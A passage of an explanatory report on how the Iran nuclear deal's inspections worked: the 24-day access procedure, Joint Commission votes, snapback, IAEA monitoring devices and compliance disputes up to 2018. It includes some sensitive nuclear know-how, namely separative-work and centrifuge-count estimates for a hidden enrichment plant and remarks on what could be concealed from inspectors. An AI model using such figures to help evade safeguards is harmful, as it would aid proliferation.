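| Days 21 to 24 | Iran carries out those means |

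Only the IAEA could start this process. A government with suspicions had to persuade the agency to act on them, and the agency had to make "relevant information" available to Iran with its request. Requests had to be made in good faith, respect Iran's sovereign rights and go no further than necessary. They could not aim to interfere with military activities, but military sites were not exempt.

Iran could offer an alternative to access, but it had to let the IAEA verify that the location had no undeclared nuclear material or prohibited activity. Annex I gives no examples of alternatives. The 14-day limit applies to reaching an arrangement, and there is no separate deadline for carrying out an agreed alternative.

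The first exchange of questions and answers has no deadline either, so *Inspections and Monitoring*, part of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the procedure "24-day (plus)". The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that the procedure could take 24 to 54 days.

The final stage is also weaker than the timetable suggests, because the Commission's members would only "advise". Hibbs and Persbo took this to mean that the powers would not themselves decide what Iran had to do. The pressure on Iran came instead from the fact that, as the Carnegie Endowment explained in 2017, a refusal would set off the dispute process and eventually the return of UN sanctions. If every stage ran its full length, sanctions would return 89 days after the request for access: 24 days for the access procedure, 35 for the dispute process and 30 at the Security Council.

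The older agreements allowed a faster start than Section Q but set no deadline for resolving disputes over access. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can ask for access on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already at a nuclear site. A state that says it cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. The safeguards agreement also allows "special inspections" of undeclared places. Section Q let the IAEA keep using both routes.

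### Five votes of eight

One complaint at a July hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives (2015) was that Iran, Russia and China would have a say in where inspectors could go. They did, but at first they could not block a request, because the United States, the E3 and the European Union had exactly the five votes needed to overrule them. If one of the five did not vote with the others, they needed Russia's or China's vote instead.

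The American withdrawal in 2018 changed this by removing one potential vote without lowering the number required. Annex IV requires the "affirmative vote of five JCPOA participants", however many attend. The annex has no quorum rule, so a member could not block a decision by staying away.

| | With the United States | Without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 7 |
| Votes needed | 5 | 5 |
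| Votes of the E3, the EU and (while a member) the United States | 5 | 4 |
| Votes of Iran, Russia and China | 3 | 3 |
| Result if the two groups disagree | Iran's side loses | Nothing passes |

After the United States left the deal in May 2018, the European members needed Russia or China to vote with them against Iran. The US departure gave Iran's side the blocking power that critics in Congress had feared in 2015.

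### Whether anyone used the procedure

The IAEA appears never to have invoked Section Q. In August 2017 the US ambassador to the United Nations, Nikki Haley, visited the agency and complained publicly that inspectors had not been to numerous undeclared sites. According to Arab News' *US demands Iran's 'undeclared nuclear sites' to be inspected* (2017), officials who attended her meetings said she had not named a site or offered new intelligence. An IAEA official said the agency would not visit a military site "just to send a political signal". The United States and its allies still had the five votes, but they could not use them until the IAEA made a request.

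The clearest opportunity to use Section Q came in January 2020, when Iran refused the agency's request to take samples at two undeclared locations where it suspected past nuclear material or activities. By its wording, Section Q covers undeclared nuclear material at undeclared locations, but the agency relied on the Additional Protocol instead. The agency stated in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) that its requests were "not related to" its work under the JCPOA. Iran, by contrast, cited the JCPOA and the Board's resolution of December 2015 to justify not answering questions about the past.

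In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and on 26 August Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Reach Agreement* reports. The agreement came seven months after the first request for access. The joint statement, which The Iran Primer published, described Iran as "voluntarily" providing that access.

The IAEA did not say why it avoided the 24-day procedure, but there are plausible reasons. The Additional Protocol gave it a legal claim that did not depend on a deal the United States had left. An appeal to the Joint Commission would have needed a Russian or Chinese vote, and a refusal would have put the whole JCPOA at risk over activities from before 2004. The protocol also worked well in ordinary cases. The European Leadership Network counts 33 visits under the protocol's access provisions in 2019. Section Q may also have encouraged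 Iran to cooperate without anyone invoking it, but the public record is not enough to test this.

### What Iran could hide in 24 days

Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, told a US Senate committee that the 24-day limit was a compromise (*Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, 2015). Iran had asked for three months, while the other side wanted a few days at most. Albright took no position on whether Congress should support the deal, but argued that 24 days was long enough for Iran to move and disguise some activities, especially if it designed the sites for quick removal.

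| Iran could probably hide | Iran would find it difficult to hide |
|---|---|
| Tests of high explosives for a weapon | Explosive tests that use natural uranium as a stand-in |
| A small workshop making centrifuges | Large-scale conversion of uranium |
| An enrichment plant with tens or at most a few hundred advanced centrifuges | An enrichment plant with thousands of centrifuges |
| | A reactor or reprocessing plant |

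The usual reply was that uranium leaves traces. Hibbs and Persbo argued that the key signs of nuclear material would remain after 24 days, and that sensitive sampling would detect any quantity of uranium that Iran had handled, if inspectors knew where to look. They accepted that Iran could remove a few uncontaminated centrifuges without leaving anything to sample, though intelligence agencies might notice the rush to evacuate.

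Iran's history offers some evidence for both views. At Kalaye Electric, a workshop where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges, it had more than six months to clean up in 2003 before inspectors took samples. They still found enriched uranium, because Iran had not replaced a ventilation duct. At Lavizan-Shian, a suspected military research site, Iran tore down the buildings and removed the soil, and the IAEA found no nuclear material. Albright concluded that Iran had learned from its mistake. But Iran had many months at Lavizan-Shian too, and it would find it hard to demolish a site within 24 days of an access request without satellites detecting the work. The demolition would not prove what had been there, but governments could still draw conclusions from it.

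The two sides agreed that large plants would be hard to hide and that weapons research without uranium would be easy to hide. They differed mainly over the small enrichment plant, where Albright assumed that good containment and advance planning could keep uranium from escaping.

The risk from that plant depended on what Iran could feed into it. Making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes 5,360 SWU. To do that in a year, 300 hidden centrifuges would each have to supply about 18 SWU, roughly twenty times the output of Iran's oldest type. Iran would also need a secret source of uranium and a secret plant to convert it to gas. But if Iran already had enough 60% enriched uranium, it would need only 126 SWU more, which 300 of the oldest machines could supply in about five to six months. The risk from a small hidden plant was therefore modest while the limits on Iran's stockpile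 held, and it grew once Iran began to accumulate highly enriched uranium.

A shorter deadline would not have helped inspectors find such a plant. *Inspections and Monitoring* judges that a tip from an intelligence agency would most likely trigger the procedure, but notes that a government might withhold one to protect its sources, or because it preferred to watch or sabotage the site. Albright wanted governments to share more intelligence with the IAEA and to respond to any delay beyond 24 hours, for instance by slowing approvals of exports to Iran.

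### Snapback

The Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to impose sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed new ones even if the IAEA had reported a flagrant breach. Resolution 2231 avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted, so that a veto would bring them back.

The procedure began when a "JCPOA participant State" notified the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the resolution failed, the six earlier resolutions took effect again at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The complaining state could stop the process by telling the Council before then that the issue had been resolved.

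A veto could therefore restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Russia or China could vote for a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, but sanctions would return if the United States, the United Kingdom or France vetoed it, or if it received fewer than nine votes. The Council could "decide otherwise" only by adopting another resolution, which was open to the same vetoes. The restored sanctions would no longer have the expiry date set by Resolution 2231, so lifting them again would require a new agreement among the permanent members.

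The procedure had two limits. It did not penalise contracts signed before it was used, provided they were consistent with both the deal and the UN resolutions, which gave some protection to companies trading with Iran. It was also due to end with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after Adoption Day, although some of Iran's commitments lasted much longer. The E3 used it in August 2025, less than two months before that date.

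Only a participant state could start snapback. The European Union had a vote in the Joint Commission but could not start snapback because it is not a state. Germany could, although it has no permanent seat on the Council. The resolution did not specify what happened when a state left the deal, and this became the central dispute when the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020. Iran was also a participant state, but it had no use for the procedure, which could only restore sanctions on Iran.

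Iran's real remedy was to reduce its own compliance. It stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". This made snapback a poor response to minor violations, because it could end the deal. Albright recommended a series of smaller penalties, such as suspending some nuclear cooperation or blocking some imports.

National sanctions were easier to restore than UN ones. The US administration promised not to reimpose the sanctions it had lifted, subject to the dispute process and the separate powers of Congress. But neither the Joint Commission nor the Security Council could stop a president who did so anyway. Governments could therefore punish Iran economically without any finding by the IAEA, as the United States did in 2018.

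### Three legal layers

The inspectors' powers came from three sources of very different legal strength. The safeguards agreement was a binding treaty. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally, without having ratified it. The remaining powers rested on the JCPOA alone, which describes Iran's measures as "voluntary". Resolution 2231 did not clearly turn those measures into legal duties, because the Security Council "urges" full implementation of the deal, though it could have ordered it.

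| Measure | Legal basis | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for all nuclear material, inspections of declared facilities, special inspections | Safeguards agreement | While Iran remains in the NPT |
| Early notice of new facilities (modified Code 3.1) | Arrangement under the safeguards agreement, which Iran promised in the JCPOA to apply again | While the safeguards agreement is in force |
| Wider declarations, access on 24 or two hours' notice | Additional Protocol | Provisional until Iran ratifies it |
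| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | JCPOA alone | 25 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | JCPOA alone | 20 years |
| Daily access to Natanz, monitoring of stored centrifuges, the 24-day procedure | JCPOA alone | 15 years |
| Online enrichment monitors and electronic seals | JCPOA alone | 15 years or longer |
| Ban on certain work relevant to designing a nuclear weapon | JCPOA alone | No end date |

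The layers overlapped in practice. The weapons-design ban in the last row, which covered work such as computer simulations of a nuclear explosion, went beyond the older agreements. But according to the Carnegie Endowment, the IAEA believed it could do 90 to 95% of the checking for this part of the deal with its powers under the Additional Protocol.

The protocol therefore mattered more than its provisional status suggests. Under the 2013 interim deal, Iran was expected to ratify it within a year of a final agreement, but the JCPOA required Iran only to "seek" ratification, by October 2023 at the latest. Iranian sources close to the talks told Hibbs and Persbo that withholding ratification gave Iran leverage over American legislators who might oppose lifting further sanctions. The United States had likewise postponed its own permanent step, promising to seek, on the same date, legislation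 to end certain sanctions.

Each side could thus wait to see whether the other kept its word before making a commitment that would be hard to reverse. The arrangement also meant that the inspectors could lose two of their three sources of authority at once if the deal broke down before 2023. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying both the protocol and the measures based only on the JCPOA, leaving the IAEA with the safeguards agreement of 1974.

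## January 2016: how the monitoring worked

The monitoring began on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, and covered two supply chains, uranium and centrifuges, that met in the enrichment halls at Natanz. Iran mined uranium, milled it into a powder called ore concentrate, converted the powder to gas at Esfahan and enriched the gas at Natanz. It also made centrifuge parts in its workshops and kept its surplus centrifuges in storage. A secret bomb programme would need both uranium and centrifuges, so the IAEA monitored the sources of each as well as the enrichment plant. Annex I set different durations for the measures.

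| Stage | Main checks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Ore concentrate | Production and inventory figures, seals, cameras | 25 years, to 2041 |
| Conversion to gas at Esfahan | Material accounting and inspections | While the safeguards agreement is in force |
| Enrichment at Natanz | Daily access | 15 years, to 2031 |
| Enrichment at Natanz | Online enrichment monitors, electronic seals | 15 years or longer |
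| Tests of the newest centrifuges | Welded pipes that remix the output | 10 years, to 2026 |
| Enriched stockpile | Weighing, sampling and seals, to enforce the 300 kg cap | Cap lasts 15 years, to 2031 |
| Centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | Numbered inventory, cameras on the machines that make them | 20 years, to 2036 |
| Stored centrifuges | Continuous monitoring with seals and cameras | 15 years, to 2031 |

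### Uranium from the mine to the stockpile

Ordinary safeguards start late in the production process. As *Inspections and Monitoring* explains, the safeguards agreement requires a full inventory only of material pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, which excludes ore concentrate. The Additional Protocol requires information about mines and mills, but not detailed accounts of the concentrate. The JCPOA filled this gap for 25 years by requiring Iran to let the IAEA verify how much concentrate the country produced, bought and held, and confirm that all of it went to the conversion plant at Esfahan or to any later plant of the same kind. The IAEA still started from Iran's own figures. In February 2016 it wrote that it was monitoring all concentrate produced or obtained by Iran "and reported by Iran to the Agency".

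The safeguards agreement applied in full at Esfahan, and inspectors audited the uranium there as they would in any other country. The JCPOA added a 15-year ban on plants that could turn research reactor fuel plates or scrap back into gas. Without that ban, Iran could have taken uranium out of the capped stockpile by making it into fuel, then later converted the fuel back into gas.

The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium only at Natanz for the first 15 years. Enrichment anywhere else would be a violation regardless of its purpose or scale, so inspectors who found it would not have to determine either. Iran restarted enrichment at Natanz on 23 January 2016, a week after Implementation Day.

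Iran tested newer centrifuges in the pilot plant at Natanz. For the two most advanced types under test, the IR-6 and IR-8, it had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams through welded pipes, which returned the uranium to its original enrichment level. Iran could learn how well the machines worked but could not collect enriched uranium from them without cutting the pipes, and the IAEA checked the welds.

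Even measuring the stockpile required some judgement. The IAEA reported in February 2016 that the stockpile had stayed within the 300 kg limit, but the total included 20 to 40 kg of uranium inside the process lines of a plant at Esfahan that turned enriched gas into powder. Nobody could weigh that material directly, and the IAEA relied on Iran's statement that it was recoverable.

### Centrifuges and their parts

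Bellows are flexible joints between sections of a centrifuge's rotor tube. The negotiators chose to have rotor tubes and bellows monitored because both are hard to make. A rotor has to survive very high speeds, so manufacturers need special steel, high-strength aluminium or carbon fibre. They shape metal tubes on flow-forming machines, which press the metal thin around a rotating core called a mandrel, and make carbon-fibre tubes on filament-winding machines.

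Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows it had, including those inside existing centrifuges, and reported each change. Inspectors could count and number the parts. Iran also declared where the parts were made and the machines that made them, and the IAEA monitored those machines continuously. On 22 February 2016, Iran declared that it had stopped making rotor tubes, and the IAEA planned to verify this at its next visit.

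The surplus centrifuges went into Hall B of the main plant at Natanz, together with the pipes, valves and electrical equipment needed to run them. There were roughly 13,000 surplus machines, according to Chin and Lincy's figures for the period before the deal. Iran could take one out only to replace a failed machine of the same type, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. It could make new IR-1s, the oldest type, only if the spare stock fell to 500 or below, and then no faster than machines were breaking down.

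These rules let the IAEA check the number of centrifuges over time. One count at Natanz would show how many machines were running that day. The records of parts, failures and replacements would also show whether any had gone elsewhere, provided Iran's first inventory was complete. *Inspections and Monitoring* warns that the IAEA might not be able to verify that it was.

### The online enrichment monitor

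Before 2016 the IAEA checked the enrichment level at Natanz by taking gas samples and sending them to its laboratories in Austria, which took three weeks or longer. For Implementation Day it installed the online enrichment monitor, a new device that continuously measures the enrichment level of the gas leaving the cascades. The IAEA had already planned such a device for enrichment plants in general and sped up its development for the JCPOA.

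The measurement relies on the radioactivity of U-235, which emits gamma rays with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). A sodium iodide crystal beside the pipe detects them. A high count could mean that the gas is highly enriched or simply that the pipe holds a lot of gas, so the device also measures pressure and temperature, which together give the density of the gas. March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, give the relation as

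E = K (R − B) / ρ

where E is the enrichment level in percent, R is the total count rate, B is the background count rate, ρ is the density of the gas and K is a calibration constant.

March-Leuba and colleagues tested the device at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States on a loop of steel pipe filled with uranium hexafluoride. In one run, the gas was enriched to 4.62% and its pressure was 25.4 Torr, about a thirtieth of an atmosphere. The detector registered about 19.4 counts a second around the 186 keV line, of which 11.8 were background. At about 27 °C the density of the gas would be 0.478 kg per cubic metre, and K for this pipe was 0.295. The formula gives

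E = 0.295 × (19.4 − 11.8) / 0.478 ≈ 4.7%

The result is within 2% of the true value, but this is a lenient test because the researchers had derived K from the same batch of gas. They also ran gas at four other enrichment levels, from natural uranium to 93.7%. For those runs, the same constant, again at 27 °C, gives results within about 8% of the true values. At the JCPOA's limit, an 8% error would be 0.3 percentage points, so a single reading could not reliably distinguish 3.67% from 3.9%, but it could easily reveal a jump to 20%. At the density in the example, gas at 3.67% would produce about 6 counts a second above background, and gas at 20% about 32.

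Long measurements in a working plant can be much more precise. Lombardi (2012), in *From the Lab to the Real World*, found that the error of a related monitor at an enrichment plant in Capenhurst, England, stayed well below 1% for about two months. The IAEA still planned to send some samples from Natanz to its laboratories, which are more precise than the monitor.

#### Background and calibration

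The background in the Oak Ridge example was larger than the signal, so any error in estimating it matters. Part of it comes from the surrounding room and part from uranium that has settled on the inside of the pipe. The contribution from the uranium deposits is harder to separate from the signal because they emit the same 186 keV gamma rays as the gas (Ely, Guerrero and colleagues, 2021, *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability*).

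The monitor separates the gas's counts from the deposit's by using changes in pressure, which happen anyway when operators connect or remove gas cylinders. As the pressure rises, the gas contributes more counts while the deposit contributes the same number. The software plots the count rate against the density of the gas and fits a straight line. The line's value at zero density, when the pipe would be empty, is the background count rate. The slope of the line is proportional to the enrichment level.

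This method fails if the pressure hardly changes. Analysts can then calculate the background from a known enrichment level, but March-Leuba and colleagues describe using the level the operator declared. A false declaration would distort later readings unless a laboratory sample independently confirmed the level.

Deposits also build up over time, so an old estimate of the background becomes wrong. An uncorrected deposit makes the gas look more enriched than it is, which is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a violation. Correcting for it takes expert analysts and adds uncertainty, according to *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The laboratory has built a successor that views the pipe through two different openings and can measure the gas and the deposit separately.

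The constant K depends on the pipe and on the range of gamma-ray energies that the analysts count. The Oak Ridge values apply only to steel pipe of one size. Unlike some other designs, the monitor doesn't need a radioactive source for calibration, so it is safer to maintain and easier to leave unattended.

#### Protection and data

Iran owned the building and controlled the electricity supply, so the IAEA needed to trust a device it left in Iranian hands for most of the day. It put all the components in sealed boxes, ran the cables between them through special tubing and used a paint that would show any attempt to tamper. Batteries kept the system running if the power failed. A computer in a sealed cabinet at the plant calculated the results, stored them and sent them in encrypted form.

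Under Annex I, Iran allowed the monitor's readings to be transmitted automatically only as far as the IAEA's working space at each nuclear site. *Inspections and Monitoring* notes that the agency could not send them straight to Vienna, as it does from some countries, so an inspector had to be in Iran to collect them. This was a small inconvenience while Iran cooperated, but Iran could cut off the data by restricting the inspectors, without touching the monitor.

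#### What the monitor could not detect

The device measures how enriched the gas is, and the IAEA needs scales and other instruments to determine how much gas there is. It measures only the gas in its own pipe, which at Natanz carried the combined output of several cascades. An operator could bypass the monitor by disconnecting one cascade and using it to make highly enriched uranium. Younkin, March-Leuba and Garner acknowledge in *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring* that the monitor would not detect this directly. It also could not provide any information about a plant that Iran had not declared.

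The monitor's speed was also of limited value in 2016, because Iran's breakout time was about a year and it could have completed only about a twentieth of the work in the three weeks that a laboratory analysis took. The monitor helped more by running between inspections, so Iran could not secretly raise the enrichment level after one sample and lower it before the next. Speed would have mattered much more if Iran had held a large stock of highly enriched uranium.

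### Seals, cameras, samples and daily visits

Other measures covered some of these blind spots. To isolate a cascade, workers would have to rearrange pipes and bring in containers for the product. Inspectors could visit any part of the main and pilot plants at Natanz daily on request. They had the same right at Fordow, where more than 1,000 centrifuges remained but no uranium was allowed.

Cameras and seals covered the time between inspectors' visits. An inspector has to visit an ordinary metal seal to check whether it has been broken, and cannot tell from the seal when that happened. An electronic seal sends light through a fibre-optic loop and records when the loop opens. In Iran, the electronic seals could transmit their status to inspectors elsewhere on the same site.

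Environmental sampling can reveal activity that seals and cameras miss because inspectors didn't put them in the right places. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium and measures their isotopes. Even well-run enrichment plants release such particles, so a secretly used cascade might leave particles enriched above the declared level. This technique had exposed the enriched uranium at Kalaye Electric in 2003.

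At a plant with a long history, it is hard to tell new uranium particles from old ones. Iran had enriched uranium to 20% at Fordow before the interim deal, and cleaning would not remove every trace. Annex I therefore called for the IAEA to establish a baseline for the uranium left there from past operations. Without that baseline, Iran could have attributed any suspicious particle to work it had done before 2014.

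Misusing the declared plant at Natanz would have been a poor choice for a government that wanted to remain undetected for months. Although sampling is slow and inspectors might not wipe the right surface, Iran would have had to prevent every leak of uranium, get around the cameras, and hide the altered pipes from inspectors who might arrive the next day.

### Who the inspectors were

Under the safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Director General proposes each inspector to the state by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. An accepted inspector is "designated" for that country. Iran can also object to an inspector it has already accepted, and in 2023 it used this power to withdraw the accreditation of experienced inspectors.

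Iran promised to raise the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months of Implementation Day. It also agreed to issue long-term visas and provide offices at nuclear sites. A larger pool made it easier for the IAEA to keep people in the country and find the right specialists, and losing a few inspectors would do less damage. Only a small share of the pool was in Iran at any one time. The IAEA later counted about 3,000 inspector days in the field each year, an average of eight people a day.

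Iran was to "generally allow" inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. British, French and German inspectors could therefore expect to be accepted, though the rule did not guarantee that Iran would accept any particular person. The rule gave no such expectation to Americans or to Canadians, whose government had cut relations in 2012.

Americans did contribute to the monitoring from outside Iran. NNSA's *OLEM* (2016), published by the US nuclear security agency, explains that American national laboratories developed the online enrichment monitor, originally to check an agreement with Russia on diluting highly enriched uranium. Ely, a physicist on leave from PNNL, led the IAEA team that turned the laboratory prototype into field equipment. Iran thus accepted an American-designed device in its most important plant while keeping American inspectors out. This worked because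 the IAEA owned and sealed the device, and because a detector on a pipe collects far less incidental information than a person walking around the plant.

### Workload and cost

The IAEA Bulletin's *Iran and the IAEA* (2016) compares the agency's effort in Iran under the interim deal and the JCPOA with its effort before 2014, when only the safeguards agreement applied.

| Compared with before 2014 | Interim deal, 2014–2016 | JCPOA, from 2016 |
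|---|---|---|
| Staff working on Iran | 78% more | 120% more |
| Days in the field | About 90% more | About twice as many |
| Surveillance images a day | Over 52% more | Over 90% more |
| Annual cost | 2.2 times | 2.3 times |

Most of the increase in the IAEA's workload came with the interim deal. In 2016 the agency's rights in Iran expanded much more than its workload did, because it could now track ore concentrate and centrifuge parts and apply the Additional Protocol. The number of inspection days is therefore a poor measure of how much a deal lets inspectors learn.

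Costs followed the same pattern. In August 2015 the IAEA put the continuing cost of the interim deal's monitoring at €0.8 million a month, or €9.6 million a year, slightly more than the €9.2 million it expected the JCPOA to add to its ordinary spending on Iran. The increase to 2.3 times the pre-2014 cost is harder to reconcile with other figures. If €9.2 million was the whole increase, the pre-2014 cost would have been about €7 million a year, but the figure given earlier for 2013 was €12 million. The two calculations probably included different expenses.

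By February 2016 the IAEA had spent €15.2 million on the interim work and on preparing for the JCPOA. Its regular budget covered €1 million of this, and donations from 31 member states covered the rest. The agency then had €8.8 million available for the JCPOA, less than it needed for the first year.

Inspectors placed some 2,000 seals on material and equipment and took hundreds of environmental samples, and the cameras captured hundreds of thousands of images a day. The IAEA carried out 385 inspections in Iran in 2018 and 432 in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*. Its inspectors spent just over 13,000 days in the field worldwide in 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*. At 3,000 days a year, Iran would have been nearly a quarter of that total.

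Tirone (2020), in *Iran Atomic Inspections Continued at a Record Pace Last Year*, gives a lower figure for Iran of 1,103 person-days for 2019. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because days in the field can include travel and other work besides formal inspections. Tirone also reports that 269 IAEA monitors and analysts focused on Iran. Much of the work was reviewing images, samples and documents far from the plants.

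### What a secret enrichment plant would have needed

If Iran had decided in 2017 to make one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in a hidden plant, the most convenient feed would have been uranium it had already enriched. The plant would have needed 739 kg of uranium at 3.67%, but the permitted stockpile held only 203 kg. Diverting that stockpile would have risked discovery and supplied only about a quarter of the material required.

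Iran could instead have started with natural uranium. The plant would have needed about six tonnes, and removing that much gas from Esfahan would have left a large shortfall in the accounts. If Iran had taken the uranium earlier, as ore concentrate, it would have had to divert about seven tonnes of a powder that the IAEA was also monitoring. To avoid both checks, Iran would have needed an undeclared mine and mill or a secret foreign supplier. It would also have needed a second conversion plant, because the inspectors would have noticed undeclared uranium passing through the one at Esfahan.

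To finish in a year, the plant would have needed between 5,400 and 6,700 IR-1 centrifuges. Hall B contained about twice that number, which is why the seals and cameras there mattered so much. Building new centrifuges would have required rotors, and the IAEA was monitoring the declared equipment for making them. Iran would therefore also have needed a hidden workshop or a stock of parts left out of its first inventory.

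To see why this helps the inspectors, suppose that the secret uranium supply, conversion plant, rotor workshop and enrichment plant each had only a 30% chance of discovery, a number invented for illustration. If those chances were independent, Iran would have a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of keeping all four secret, and somebody would have a 76% chance of finding at least one. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a government that was good at hiding one facility would probably be good at hiding the others. That would lower the 76%. On the other hand, finding one site might lead investigators to the rest.

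*Inspections and Monitoring* judges a complete secret supply chain possible but very unlikely, provided that American and allied intelligence agencies kept watching Iran effectively. Because of the IAEA's monitoring, Iran would have needed more hidden facilities to cheat, but intelligence agencies were more likely than inspectors to find them. The inspectors could then follow up a tip by asking for access to the undeclared site.

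Monitoring was weakest for centrifuge production. Iran's missile programme used the same kinds of flow-forming and filament-winding machines, and similar steel, aluminium and carbon fibre. Iran did not have to declare equipment that it used only for missiles, so it could have moved some to centrifuge work without disturbing anything under the IAEA's cameras. Uranium was harder to obtain unnoticed because Iran would have needed tonnes of it from a mine or a supplier.

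The protection would also have weakened in 2031, when the cap on the enriched uranium stockpile was due to expire, well before the monitoring of ore concentrate was due to end. Iran could then lawfully have accumulated enough enriched uranium to supply a hidden plant without needing a secret mine or conversion plant. The IAEA would still have audited the declared stock under the safeguards agreement, but it would have had much less time to detect a diversion, and governments would have had less time to respond.

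## 2016 to February 2021: the record before and after the US withdrawal

From early 2016 the IAEA reported on Iran's performance every three months. Until the summer of 2019 it found Iran within nearly every limit, and the exceptions were small. The United States nevertheless left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, openly and in stages, while the inspectors kept their access.

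### What the inspectors found up to 2018

The IAEA listed its measurements against each commitment but did not state that Iran was in full compliance. Albright and Stricker (2017) approved of this in *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, because they thought the judgement belonged to governments and the Joint Commission. Amano came closest to a verdict in March 2018, when he told the Board that Iran was "implementing its nuclear-related commitments" (UN News, *Collapse of Iran nuclear deal would be 'great loss'*).

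Officials in both the Obama and Trump administrations certified that Iran was keeping its commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service. General John Hyten, who commanded US nuclear forces, said in September 2017 that Iran was operating under the deal's restrictions (Arms Control Association's *EU Affirms Iran Deal Compliance, Rejects Renegotiation*).

Inspectors also used their wider rights to look at places outside the main plants. Albright and Stricker learned that, from the summer of 2016, inspectors made short-notice visits to at least two sites at Natanz connected with assembling centrifuge rotors. One was a new workshop where much of the equipment was still in boxes.

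In January 2018 the IAEA asked Iran about its plans for nuclear-powered ships and reminded it that modified Code 3.1 required Iran to provide design information as soon as it decided to build a facility for them. Iran replied in April that no facility would be involved for the first five years.

### Two excesses of heavy water

Iran twice exceeded the JCPOA's 130-tonne limit on its heavy water stock. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Such reactors can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. On 17 February 2016, a month after Implementation Day, the IAEA measured 130.9 tonnes, as SBS reported, and within a week Iran had shipped 20 tonnes abroad.

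The second excess was smaller but harder to excuse. Inspectors measured 130.0 tonnes of heavy water on 25 October 2016, and on 2 November Amano raised the matter with Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. On 8 November the IAEA measured 130.1 tonnes. Iran then offered to send five tonnes abroad and increased the amount to 11. Inspectors sealed the shipment before it left Iran on 19 November, and the IAEA checked the quantity at its destination on 6 December. Amano told the Board that "such situations should be avoided in future" (JURIST's *IAEA* (2016)).

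The deal required Iran to make excess heavy water available for export and deliver it to the buyer, and Iran argued that this let it keep any excess nobody wanted to buy. The other parties rejected this argument. Blanc and Acton (2017), in *The Trump Administration and the Iran Nuclear Deal*, call Iran's reading "specious" and say it raised questions about Iran's good faith. They add that Iran had disabled its Arak reactor, so it had no reactor in which the extra heavy water could have been used to produce plutonium for weapons. The IAEA does not normally monitor heavy water, yet it detected an excess of less than a tenth of one per cent.

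Critics objected to how the parties resolved the problem. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, pointed out in *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016) that in February 2016 the IAEA had reported the first shipment before verifying it. Albright and Stricker heard from US officials that, until November 2016, no inspectors were monitoring the 70 tonnes of Iranian heavy water then in Oman. They also argued that heavy water in Oman still belonged to Iran and should count. By their count, Iran had 135.2 tonnes in February 2017, not the 124.2 tonnes that the IAEA measured inside the country.

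The critics had the stronger textual argument, because storing heavy water in Oman is not delivering it to a buyer. The practical risk was slight, though, since Iran could not use heavy water that was in another country. Russia later traded natural uranium for a shipment of it, and in February 2017 the IAEA verified that 125.4 tonnes of the uranium had arrived in Iran and gone to the conversion plant at Esfahan. That was enough for about 20 bombs if Iran had enriched all of it, but the 300 kg cap on enriched uranium prevented that as long as Iran complied with it.

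### Who decided what counted

The uranium cap caused a similar dispute. In early 2016 the IAEA counted 20 to 40 kg of enriched uranium inside the equipment of the powder plant at Esfahan. A year later Iran estimated the amount at 99.9 kg, which the IAEA found consistent with its own assessment. With the 101.7 kg held elsewhere, the total was 201.6 kg, 1.2 kg below the cap.

In January 2017 the Joint Commission agreed that the uranium in the equipment would stop counting toward the stockpile limit once Iran began flushing the plant with depleted uranium, which would make the enriched uranium hard to recover. The reported stockpile halved (Murphy, 2017, *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting with Limit*). Albright and Stricker doubted that the material was unrecoverable. They estimated that an earlier exemption for low-level waste covered another 50 to 100 kg.

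If Iran had recovered all the exempted uranium, it would have had 250 to 300 kg of uranium enriched to up to 3.67%, well above the permitted 202.8 kg. But 300 kg would contain at most 11 kg of U-235, less than half a significant quantity. By the separative work formula, the extra uranium would have saved Iran about a tenth of the work needed to make a bomb starting from the permitted stock, so the exemptions weakened the cap but did not come close to defeating it.

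Another dispute concerned the IR-6, an advanced centrifuge. In a confidential research plan, Iran had committed to testing "roughly 10" of them, and it reportedly ran up to 13. According to Blanc and Acton, even the Western parties at first disagreed about what "roughly" meant. They reportedly settled on 11, and Iran kept to that number without accepting the interpretation.

In each of these disputes, the IAEA determined a quantity and the parties decided what the limit meant. This arrangement kept the agency out of arguments over the deal's text, but it allowed the parties to relax a limit in private. The Joint Commission kept its exemptions secret until December 2016 and January 2017, when it released nine documents.

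### The case against the inspections

#### Thin public reports

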